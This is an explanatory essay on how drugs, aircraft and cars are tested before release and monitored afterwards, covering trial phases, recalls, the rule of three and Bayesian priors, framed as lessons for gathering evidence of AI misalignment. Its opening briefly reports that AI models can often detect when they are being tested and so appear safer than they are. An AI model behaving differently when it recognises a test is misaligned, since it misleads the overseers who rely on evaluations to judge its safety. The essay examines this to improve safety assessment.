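# Post-market surveillance and pre-release testing in drugs, aviation and vehicle safety, and what they teach about evidence of AI misalignment

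## How drugs, aircraft and cars are tested before release and watched afterwards

AI researchers call a system misaligned when it acts against what its developers or users intend, for reasons other than lack of ability. They look for misalignment in the system's ordinary work for real users and in scenarios they write to see whether it will misbehave. Some researchers trust only what turns up in real use, because a contrived scenario may reveal little about how the system behaves outside it. Others think such scenarios can reveal misbehaviour that has not yet appeared in real use. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) leaned towards the second view in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They wanted policymakers to count simulation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) as evidence alongside observed harm, and pointed out that nobody needs to see a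 nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. They also acknowledged that AI models can often detect a test, which could make them look safer than they are.

Makers and regulators of drugs, aircraft and cars have faced the same choice for decades. Before a product goes into general use, they run pre-release tests, which are trials, certification tests or crash tests under conditions the tester sets. Afterwards they collect field evidence, which is anything they learn from the product in ordinary use, from a single complaint to a continuous recording. The United States is a convenient example because its drug, aviation and vehicle safety agencies split the work between the two stages very differently.

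### Drugs

A company with a promising compound first studies it in animals, then applies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to give it to people. FDA reviewers have 30 days to respond and can halt the plan if it would put volunteers at unreasonable risk. Three phases of human trials follow. The figures in this table come from FDA's *Step 3*, the agency's public outline of clinical research.

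| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Look for early signs of benefit, and more side effects | About 33% |
| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Establish whether the drug benefits a specific group of patients | 25 to 30% |

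Multiplying the last column shows that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase I get through every stage. Each trial follows a protocol, a plan that fixes in advance who may take part, what dose they get and what the researchers will measure. Large trials usually also have a control group, which receives a placebo or an existing treatment, and the researchers normally assign people to groups at random. Phase III supplies most of the safety data that the FDA has when it decides whether to approve a drug, but those data come from only a few thousand people who met the protocol's entry rules.

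According to a companion page, FDA's *Step 5*, nobody can have complete information about a drug's safety when it is approved, and more emerges over months and years on the market. Doctors, patients and manufacturers therefore keep reporting suspected reactions through a programme called MedWatch. The agency also draws on large databases of health records and insurance claims under its Sentinel Initiative. If a problem looks real, the FDA can add cautions to the drug's dosage or usage information, or take stronger measures.

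Modern drug monitoring began with thalidomide. The West German company Grünenthal put it on sale in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, separately linked it to missing or shortened limbs in newborns. By then it had harmed roughly 10,000 children. Few countries had any routine way to gather doctors' reports of suspected side effects, so the discovery depended on individual doctors happening to see several cases. Britain opened its Yellow Card scheme for these reports in 1964, and the World Health Organization began pooling national reports in 1968.

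### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) becomes involved in a new aircraft long before there is anything to test. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate, the agency's approval of a design, and FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process that follows into seven phases. Early on, the FAA and the manufacturer settle which rules the aircraft must meet, and the FAA can write special conditions for features too new to fit the existing rules. The manufacturer then drafts a plan for each rule, stating whether it will show compliance by test, analysis, inspection or simulation, and FAA engineers must agree that the method is sound. Inspectors check that the prototype matches the drawings, and pilots fly it, only after that agreement. The FAA estimates that a new type takes five to nine years to certify. It delegates some of the checking to qualified people inside the manufacturers,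 but maintains that it has never let companies certify their own aircraft.

After certification, the manufacturer must still notify the FAA of any failure, malfunction or defect it learns of in its products, as the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* explains. An FAA review board then considers whether the condition is unsafe. Under eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive when an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design. Evidence of a fault in a single aircraft can therefore justify action across a fleet, provided there is reason to think the design is to blame. A directive is a binding order that can require inspections, repairs or limits on how crews operate the aircraft. The FAA normally publishes a proposal and invites comments first, but in an emergency the directive takes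 effect as soon as owners receive it.

Crews also provide field evidence by reporting incidents, including their own mistakes. In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that investigators found another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976 to fill this gap, and the system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. Flight tests would not have caught the hazard at Dulles, because it lay in how pilots interpreted an instruction.

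### Cars

No federal agency approves a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer itself certifies that the vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, a set of minimum performance requirements. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks some of these certifications afterwards. NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* describes a programme, running since 1968, that buys new vehicles from dealers and sends them to contract laboratories for testing. The National Academies' 2012 chapter *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Vehicle Safety Programs* compares this with the FAA's approach and gives some reasons for the difference. Aircraft cost far more to develop, and they have to keep flying when something breaks, whereas a car can often respond to a fault by shutting down its engine.

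NHTSA also crash-tests cars and rates them for buyers on a scale of one to five stars. In the current programme it drives the car into a fixed barrier at 35 mph, runs a 3,015-pound moving barrier into its side at 38.5 mph, and pulls it sideways into a pole at 20 mph. It uses belted dummies inside the car to measure injuries. The rollover rating is based on a calculation of how top-heavy the car is and a driving manoeuvre.

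A vehicle can meet every standard and still be recalled. The National Academies give the example of a windscreen that passes its impact test but then shatters by itself in summer heat, which NHTSA can treat as a safety defect. The agency relies heavily on owners' complaints to find such faults. Around 2010, nine screeners and analysts worked through more than 30,000 complaints a year. They read the owners' accounts of what happened because owners often blame the wrong component. No set number of complaints triggers an investigation, according to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. A preliminary evaluation, which draws on the manufacturer's records, should take up to eight months, and a fuller engineering analysis up to 18 months.

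In one case from the National Academies chapter, investigators used both kinds of evidence, first complaints that pointed to a fault and then a test that showed how the car behaved when it occurred. The fault was in stability control, the system that brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Among about 40,000 cars, NHTSA had 58 complaints and four crashes in which the system braked when it should not have. The manufacturer's records added 2,424 warranty claims for repairs to one sensor connector. Investigators then reproduced the fault by feeding in different voltages. The car normally detected a bad sensor signal and switched the system off in under a second, but some voltages could delay detection by several seconds. The manufacturer recalled the cars in 2010.

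Manufacturers issued 891 vehicle recalls in 2025, covering 29.3 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). Of these, 242 were for failing a federal standard and 649, nearly three in four, were for safety defects. These figures show how much fault-finding happens after vehicles are released. They don't show that the standards are failing, because manufacturers have a strong incentive to fix breaches before cars reach dealers, and breaches fixed in time never become recalls. NHTSA says it influenced 102 of the year's recalls, which covered just over half of the recalled vehicles.

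### Exposure, confounding and fidelity

A count of failures means little until it is divided by exposure, the amount of use that produced it, such as patients treated, hours flown or miles driven. The National Academies chapter gives the example of US road deaths, which fell by roughly a third between 1980 and 2010, a drop of about 18,000 to 32,788. But Americans drove almost twice as far in 2010, so deaths per mile fell by about two-thirds. The choice of unit matters too. Much of an airliner's risk comes around take-off and landing, so a rate per hour makes long flights look safer than short ones, and a rate per flight may be the fairer comparison.

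Even a proper rate can mislead because of confounding, a difference between users and non-users, other than the product, that could explain a difference in outcomes. Suppose doctors prefer a new painkiller for patients with a history of stomach trouble because they believe it is gentler. Those patients will have more stomach bleeds than patients on the old drug, so the new drug will look dangerous even if it is the safer of the two. Confounding can also make a car look safer than it is, if cautious drivers buy the model with the best safety reputation and then crash less because they are cautious. A randomised trial addresses confounding by assigning the drug by chance, so that the two groups are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure.

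This makes the trial less like ordinary practice. Medical researchers call a drug's effect under trial conditions its efficacy, and its effect in everyday care its effectiveness. Entry rules often exclude people with other serious illnesses, and staff watch participants for early signs of harm and remind them to take their tablets. Ordinary patients may be older, skip doses, or take several other medicines that the trial did not allow. A drug can therefore be safe and efficacious in a trial but less safe or less effective in everyday care, even if the trial was run correctly.

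Fidelity is how closely a test or study reproduces the conditions it is meant to represent, so it always depends on the question. NHTSA's frontal test, which uses a fixed barrier, represents a collision between two cars of similar weight, so the agency tells buyers not to compare frontal ratings across cars that differ by more than 250 pounds. The same test has low fidelity for a collision between a small car and a large pickup. Field evidence has a similar problem. Ten years of records from adult patients are as realistic as evidence about adults gets, but they may be a poor guide once doctors start prescribing the drug to children.

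### Three factors of expected harm

A simple formula helps to sort out what each kind of evidence can measure:

**expected harm = how often a situation arises × chance of failure in that situation × harm given failure**

Road-safety researchers have long used a breakdown similar to the formula above. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, described traffic safety in terms of exposure, risk and consequence. *Traffic safety*, a page on the European automated-vehicle website Connected Automated Driving, uses the same three factors to account for deaths and injuries. The formula's first factor is narrower than exposure, because it counts how often one particular situation comes up within a given amount of use.

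A hypothetical car has a lane-keeping system that sometimes misreads temporary markings in roadworks and steers into the barrier. The car meets a stretch with confusing markings once every 10,000 miles, the system fails on one such stretch in 5,000, and one in 50 of the resulting crashes kills someone. If all the cars of this model together cover 5 billion miles a year, they meet 500,000 of these stretches, which lead to 100 crashes and two deaths.

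A crash test mainly measures the last factor. It could show that hitting a barrier at that speed kills about one time in 50, but the result would be the same if the lane-keeping system never failed. A simulator of the kind aircraft manufacturers use for certification can estimate the middle factor. Engineers could put the system through 50,000 confusing stretches and expect about ten failures, but because they put the roadworks in the simulation themselves, the test doesn't show how often real drivers meet any. Crash records from the field give the product of all three factors, in this case 100 crashes and two deaths over 5 billion miles. Measuring the first factor separately requires recording ordinary driving and counting the confusing stretches, including those where nothing went wrong.

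So if road authorities double the amount of roadworks next year, expected deaths rise from two to four while both test results stay the same. The field record is limited too, because it would look the same if confusing stretches were ten times rarer and the system failed on one in 500 of them. A driver who commutes through roadworks every day would badly want to know which of the two is true.

Multiplying averages in the formula can give the wrong answer if the factors are correlated. If the system misreads markings mostly at high speed, and high-speed crashes are also deadlier, the product of the two averages is too low. Defining the situation more narrowly, for example as roadworks at 70 mph, mostly fixes this. The formula also covers only one situation at a time, so total harm is the sum over all situations. A test programme can include only situations that somebody thought of, and any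 others can appear only in field evidence, after they have happened.

NHTSA's overall star rating already combines the two kinds of evidence along these lines. The agency weights the injury probabilities from its tests by the share of real-world injuries that each type of crash accounts for. The rollover part also partly covers the middle factor, since it estimates how readily the car tips over. For frontal and side crashes, though, the rating assumes a collision has happened, so a car with poor brakes that crashed twice as often as its rivals could still earn five stars for protecting the people inside.

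## What a passed test or a clean record can rule out

Suppose 3,000 patients take a new drug in trials and none develops liver failure. The drug may still cause liver failure, because a rare side effect can easily fail to appear in 3,000 people. A short calculation gives the highest plausible rate, and the same calculation applies to flights without a crash or miles without a death.

### The rule of three

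Say that each use of a product fails with probability *p*, and that the outcome of one use has no bearing on the next. One use goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* uses in a row all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

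Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

**p ≈ 3/n**

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for any *n* above 30 and credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 6%.

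For the trial of 3,000 patients, the bound is 1 in 1,000. A side effect that occurs in 1 patient in 10,000 is ten times rarer than that, and the trial has a 74% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of containing no case. The company would need 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If a million people take the drug after approval, about 100 will suffer the side effect.

The "95%" means that if the true rate were above 1 in 1,000, a trial this size would come out clean less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, because that chance also depends on what was known about the drug beforehand.

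Drug regulators accept samples of this size, and smaller ones for slow-acting harms. ICH E1, a guideline from the international body that sets common testing rules for medicines, covers drugs taken for more than six months for diseases that aren't life-threatening. FDA put it into effect in the United States with *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995). ICH regards 300 to 600 patients as usually enough to track, over time, side effects that affect 0.5% to 5% of patients. The rule of three gives the same lower figure, since 3/600 is 0.5%. For harms that appear only after long use, ICH accepts 100 patients treated for at least a year, so even if none of them is harmed, the true rate could be as high as 3%. If a side effect strikes one patient in 100 during the tenth month, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 will have it.

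Because the bound is a worst case, it is a poor estimate of the risk. If one drug has a clean record in 300 patients and another in 3,000, their bounds are 1% and 0.1%, but nothing in the data suggests that the second is safer. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using the rule for such comparisons and notes that combining several of these bounds makes the result even more pessimistic.

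### When some failures go unnoticed

So far, the calculation assumes that somebody would have noticed any failure. Now let people notice each failure only with probability *s*. A use then leads to a *noticed* failure with probability *p* × *s*, and a record with none of those limits *p* × *s* to 3/*n*. Dividing by *s* gives

**p ≈ 3/(n × s)**

If a million uses produce no known failure and detection is perfect, the record rules out failure rates above 3 in a million. If only one failure in ten comes to light (*s* = 0.1), it rules out only rates above 3 in 100,000. Even if 30 of the million uses had failed, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that nobody noticed any of the failures.

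*s* can't be estimated from a clean record alone, because the record looks the same whether the product is safe or the observers are inattentive. It can be estimated, for example, by planting known faults and counting how many the observers catch, or by comparing the record with a fuller one. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, puts US road crashes at 190 per 100 million miles on reported figures and 382 after allowing for unreported ones. For injuries the figures are 77 and 103, so *s* is about 0.5 for crashes and 0.75 for injuries.

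An average *s* can also hide a blind spot. If doctors nearly always link a sudden rash to a new drug but almost never link a slow loss of kidney function to it, the record provides a good deal of evidence about rashes and almost none about kidney damage. Adding more patients won't fix that until someone measures kidney function.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

In civil aviation, the usual target for a system whose failure could destroy the aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite an estimate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

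Showing this rate by the rule of three would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for ten aircraft flying day and night. Butler and Finelli (1993), both at NASA, worked through a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Testers with ten copies of the system would wait about 114,000 years on average for one failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten.

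Finding and repairing faults during the test doesn't solve this problem. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones take longer to find because they cause failures less often. Littlewood and Strigini mention data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can give confidence that it hasn't.

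They also found that, for an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, *t* hours without failure give an even chance of another *t* hours without failure. A thousand clean hours therefore give an even chance of a thousand more, but very weak support for a claim about the next billion.

Aircraft may still meet the target. Years of service can show that an airliner type has had very few accidents, but regulators have to certify it long before then, so they have had to decide on other grounds. *Design for Validation* reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, an early airliner that depended on flight-critical digital electronics, although the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the software. Civil aviation's software guidelines left out numerical limits on software errors because no available method could support them,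 and called for good development practice instead. By contrast, guidelines from Britain's nuclear inspectors never allowed plant designers to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so any further safety had to come from separate equipment. It is feasible to support a claim at that level by testing, which would take about 30,000 demands without a failure.

### How far a driverless car would have to drive

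Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and three divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 test cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and would have to do so without a single death.

| What the test driving should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
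| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures seen | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it matches human drivers' | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| That a car 20% safer than human drivers really is safer | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

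The second row is so much larger than the first because measuring a death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, while a high rate can be ruled out without observing any. The last row allows a one in five chance that the test misses a real improvement. Test driving looks hopeless for answering these questions about deaths, but it could answer them about crashes in a few years at most.

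The software engineer Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly because nothing limits the fleet to 100 cars. By his arithmetic, 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether test driving can justify letting the public use the cars at all. A fleet of 100,000 would already be in public use, as Waymo's robotaxi service is, whatever its mileage. Both arguments are right about the questions they address. Researchers can eventually measure a death rate from mass use, but people on the road bear the risk in the meantime.

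### Prior evidence and the analysis of parts

Strigini's more substantial objection is that the RAND calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody puts a driverless car on the road without reasons to think it safe. Bayesian statistics can include those reasons in a starting probability and update it as the miles accumulate.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how much this helps. Suppose a company aims to build a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and its simulations and checks of the emergency systems justify 90% confidence that it has succeeded. To be cautious, they assumed the least favourable starting beliefs consistent with that 90%, which assign the remaining 10% to the car being only just worse than human drivers. Such a car is the hardest to detect because it too can drive a long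 way without killing anyone.

The starting odds are then 9 to 1 in favour of the safer car, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. A car at the human rate has a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and the safer car has a more than 99% chance. Dividing the first chance by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.47. A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the hazard is real, divided by its probability if the hazard is not. Dividing 9 by 0.47 gives about 19, so 69 million clean miles are enough, a quarter of RAND's figure. But a sceptic who starts with only 10% confidence in the company needs 476 million, well above RAND's figure.

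The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the prior, which the company has to justify. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method with an unbroken run of *n* successful products. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next product succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes would justify a probability of 92%, but only if the earlier products were as similar to the new one as they were to each other, and if people had run them long enough to know that they succeeded. For very demanding targets, few developers could show that either condition holds. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* nevertheless makes a good case for stating prior beliefs openly. Supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when nobody has seen a failure, and deliberately cautious bounds can backfire when used in a later calculation.

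Relying on strong priors also makes an argument easier to undermine when something goes wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that, after 43 deaths, supporting a claim that the car is 20% safer than human drivers would require 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion by the conventional method. The detail recorded about a failure also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether to allow a planned manoeuvre. It can intervene needlessly or miss a real danger. In one of their examples, the software makes a single error after nearly a trillion correct decisions. An assessor who ignores the type of error would require roughly 10 billion further correct decisions before trusting the software as much as before. One who considers it would require about 10 trillion or,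 with weaker prior knowledge, could never regain the same confidence.

Engineers can also test the parts separately and calculate the reliability of the whole. This works well for electronic hardware that wears out or breaks, because separate boxes with separate power supplies are unlikely to fail at the same moment. Butler and Finelli examined whether it works for software. Suppose three teams write the same program, the computer uses the majority answer, and each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If the errors are independent, two versions will be wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours, although no test lasted more than a few million runs.

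The calculation is wrong if the versions tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance of failure could then be as high as 1% per hour. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The likely reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly. Testers would have to run the versions together to show that joint errors are rare enough, and that would take as long as testing the complete system.

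### Stress testing

When failures are too rare to see at ordinary loads, engineers can raise the load. They run electronics hot, or bend a wing further than any gust would, and weak parts may fail within days. To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use from these tests, they need a model relating the two loads. If an hour at the high load does as much damage as *A* ordinary hours, then *n* test hours without a failure count as *A* × *n* ordinary hours, and the upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3/(*A* × *n*).

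Suppose engineers test a rubber seal at 60°C above its working temperature. Their model assumes that the failure rate doubles with every 10°C, so *A* is 2⁶, or 64. After 10,000 hours of testing without a failure, they can claim fewer than one failure per 213,000 hours of ordinary use. If the rate in fact rises by only half with every 10°C, *A* is about 11 and the same test supports a claim of only fewer than one per 38,000 hours. The engineers can't detect this mistake from a test with no failures. To check the model, they would have to observe failures at several temperatures above the working one and compare the rates with the model's predictions. Even then, they would be extrapolating to the working temperature.

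The problem is worse if the seal fails by a different mechanism in use. If it cracks in cold weather, no amount of heat will reveal that, and the bound from the hot test doesn't apply to cracking. The test can also reject a sound part, because extreme heat might melt an adhesive that would have held for decades at normal temperatures.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, surviving a heavy load shows that a system can be trusted with an ordinary one only if engineers can identify the stress that causes failure and the system's behaviour changes smoothly as that stress rises. Software usually meets neither condition. A booking system that survives 10,000 simultaneous requests may still crash on a single request dated 29 February. They therefore saw stress testing of software as more useful for finding bugs than for measuring reliability. A failure under stress is still worth investigating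 because it shows that a fault exists, even if nobody can tell how often it would matter.

Testers can sometimes run a test faster than real time instead of changing the load. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a day in service, but can process ten a second on test, would need about 1.3 years of testing to reach the strict aviation target. A flight-control computer already receives ten or more inputs a second in service, so there is little idle time to remove. Systems that receive inputs less often usually do more work on each one, and the tester also has to check every answer, so both limit how much a test can be sped up.

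### Independent uses, an unchanged product and unchanged conditions

The rule of three assumes that all *n* uses are independent and involve the same product in the same conditions. Strigini concedes that this is normally wrong, but he defends the calculation as a best case, because a record that is too short to support a claim when every mile counts is certainly too short when only some miles do.

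Uses are not independent if they succeed or fail in groups. A car that drives the same ten-mile commute 100,000 times has covered a million miles, but if its failures depend on the layout of the road, those drives have tested only ten miles. If uses come in blocks of *m* that share one outcome, there are only *n*/*m* separate trials and the bound rises to 3*m*/*n*. Salako and Muhammad found that, once they allowed for doubt about independence, the confidence an assessor could safely hold first rose and then fell towards zero as clean results accumulated. A very long clean run may mean that the software is good, but it may also mean that conditions have stayed easy for a long time, and in the worst case the second explanation becomes relatively more likely as the run gets longer.

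Strictly, any change to the product resets *n* to zero, but that is too harsh for a small repair, so Zhao and colleagues asked how far an old version's record can support a new one. Their old version had driven the 69 million clean miles it needed. If the new version is certainly no worse, it needs no further miles. With 99% confidence that it is no worse, it needs about 19 million, and with 80% confidence, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's requirement because the 90% confidence in the design belonged to the old version and carries over to the new one only through the comparison.

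Zhao and colleagues used the same figures for a car that moves to a new city, where the product stays the same but the conditions change. A simpler adjustment is often possible when the old record contains some of the new conditions. If a fraction *f* of the uses took place in the new conditions, the bound for them is 3/(*n* × *f*). Suppose 150 of the 3,000 trial patients were over 75. With no liver failure in the whole trial, the bound is 0.1% for patients like the trial's average but 2% for the over-75s. If the trial enrolled no children, *f* is zero and there is no bound for them.

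## Controlled tests before release, and products built to pass them

Testers choose what happens in a drug trial or on a test track. This control lets them use a few hundred patients or a few crash tests to settle some questions that years of field evidence might leave open. The calculations above leave out this advantage because they count a mile on a test track, like a mile on a public road, as one more chance to fail.

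### What testers gain from control

Random assignment controls for confounding, so testers mainly have to rule out chance. Suppose 25 of 500 patients on a new drug have a heart attack, compared with 10 of 500 on a placebo. If the drug were harmless, a gap that large would appear in only about one in a hundred trials, so the drug is the most likely explanation.

Testers can also choose the dose, giving one group 10 mg and another 20 mg. If a side effect is twice as common at 20 mg, the drug is very probably the cause. In everyday care, a doctor may have raised the dose because the patient was getting worse, so the illness could produce the same pattern.

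Engineers can repeat a crash almost exactly. If they run two identical cars into a wall at the same speed and change only the seat belt, any difference beyond the normal variation between runs comes from the belt. They can also create dangerous situations on purpose. Few children are leaning on the dashboard when an airbag fires, and nobody could put a real child there for a test. In 1996 NHTSA's engineers put child-sized dummies in that position and fired the airbags (Kahane, 2006, *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*).

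### One drug trial and one crash test

When the FDA reviews a drug, it relies most on a few "pivotal" trials. Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, examined 253 of them from approvals in 2015 to 2017. The median trial treated 467 patients, about 280 of them with the new drug, and lasted 24 weeks. A trial of that size for a new diabetes pill would go roughly like this:

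1. The researchers write a protocol that names the main outcome in advance. Here it is haemoglobin A1c, a blood measure of average sugar levels over the past two or three months.
2. Doctors screen volunteers against the entry rules and turn away, for example, people with failing kidneys.
3. A computer assigns each patient at random to the new pill or a placebo.
4. The two pills look identical, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which. Otherwise doctors might look harder for side effects in patients on the new drug.
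5. Patients come back every few weeks for blood tests, and staff write down every complaint, whether or not it seems related to the pill.
6. After 24 weeks, statisticians compare the two groups. They count each patient in the group the computer chose, even if the patient stopped taking the pills.

Some pivotal trials are less strict. Zhang and colleagues found that 82% used random assignment and 68% concealed from both patients and doctors who was getting which treatment. About 18% had no comparison group, mostly in the FDA's special programmes for serious diseases. Outside those programmes, 98% were randomised.

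Haemoglobin A1c is a surrogate end point, a biological measure that researchers expect to predict a benefit patients would notice. About 59% of the trials used a surrogate as their main outcome, while 23% used a clinical outcome such as death or time in hospital. Surrogates keep trials small and short, because blood sugar changes within weeks and heart attacks take years to accumulate. But researchers enrol only enough patients to show a change in blood sugar, and must judge safety from the same patients. If none of the 280 people on the pill develops liver failure, the rule of three lets them exclude only rates above about 1.1%.

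Kahane describes the crash test that shaped early American airbags. Technicians put an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in each front seat. (A second run used belted dummies.) The car hit a rigid barrier head-on at 30 mph. The bumper stopped at once, but for roughly the first 50 milliseconds the cabin and the dummies kept moving at close to 30 mph while the front of the car crumpled. In that time, sensors had to detect the crash and the airbags had to fill completely. Over the next 50 to 75 milliseconds, the cabin came to a stop, and the dummies flew forward into the bags and squeezed the gas out through vents. Instruments in the dummies recorded the forces, and the limit for the chest was 60 times the force of gravity.

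### Safety problems that emerged after approval

In 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues published a study in the medical journal JAMA of the safety events that followed the approval of 222 novel drugs by the FDA from 2001 to 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and FDA safety communications. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reported that 123 events affected 32% of the drugs over a median of 11.7 years. Of these events, 61 were boxed warnings, 59 were safety communications and three were withdrawals. The median time to a drug's first event was 4.2 years, according to Fricker at the news site ecancer.

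The trials were too small and too short to find many of these problems. For approvals in 2005 to 2007, in the middle of Downing's period, Zhang and colleagues found that the median pivotal trial gave the new drug to 243 patients and lasted 16 weeks. If no patient in two such trials had a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. A 16-week trial will also miss heart damage that appears only after a year of use, however many patients it enrols.

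A trial's entry rules can hide a problem too. If a drug harms the liver only when taken with an antibiotic that the protocol forbids, enrolling many more people won't reveal the damage.

Downing's count doesn't show that the FDA misjudged a third of the drugs. Only three of the 222 left the market, so the agency's overall judgement that the benefits outweighed the risks mostly stood. Some later warnings also concern risks that the trials did find. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, which covers drugs for rare diseases that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2018, reports that 31 of them had serious safety events after approval, but 23 already carried a boxed warning, which the FDA strengthened. However, Downing's count leaves out any harm that nobody has yet connected to a drug.

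The 4.2 years includes the time it took for doctors to prescribe the drug widely, then for somebody to notice a pattern, and for the FDA to decide what to do about it, so it doesn't measure how long the harms took to develop, either.

Downing and colleagues found more postmarket safety events among biologics (drugs made from living cells), psychiatric drugs, drugs the FDA approved close to its deadline, and drugs with accelerated approval. Accelerated approval lets a drug for a serious disease reach patients based on a surrogate end point while the company gathers further evidence. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* gives a median of only 164 patients in the pivotal trials behind each such approval from 2009 to 2018.

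*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took some safety action on 36 of them (69%), with a median of 2.2 years to the first. This is about twice the 32% in Downing's study, mostly because it includes ordinary additions to the label's "warnings and precautions", which 33 drugs received. If only boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals count, as in Downing's study, the figure is at most 12 drugs (23%), over a shorter follow-up than Downing's.

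They also found that later safety actions were more common among drugs that were checked more closely. For 13 of the drugs, the follow-up studies that the FDA required had to include a safety analysis, and 12 of those drugs had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Part of the gap may arise because the FDA asks for safety analyses where it already has doubts, but the lower rate for the other drugs is probably also partly due to less thorough checking.

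### Airbags built to stop an unbelted man

A carmaker knows the exact conditions of the test and can keep adjusting a design until it passes, whereas a drug company can't change a molecule much once trials begin.

In the early 1980s fewer than 15% of Americans wore seat belts, so it made sense for NHTSA to require protection for people without them. To stop a grown man moving forward at nearly 30 mph, an airbag has to inflate very fast. Kahane explains that some early designs burst out with enough force to kill anyone in the first two or three inches of their path. A baby in a rear-facing seat was always that close to the passenger airbag. Unbelted children slid towards it when the driver braked, and short drivers often sat close to the steering wheel.

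By January 2009 NHTSA had confirmed that airbags had killed 296 people in crashes they should have survived: 191 children, 92 drivers and 13 adult passengers. Deaths peaked at 52 in 1997. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009), which records these deaths, also estimates that airbags had saved 28,244 lives, about 95 for every person they killed.

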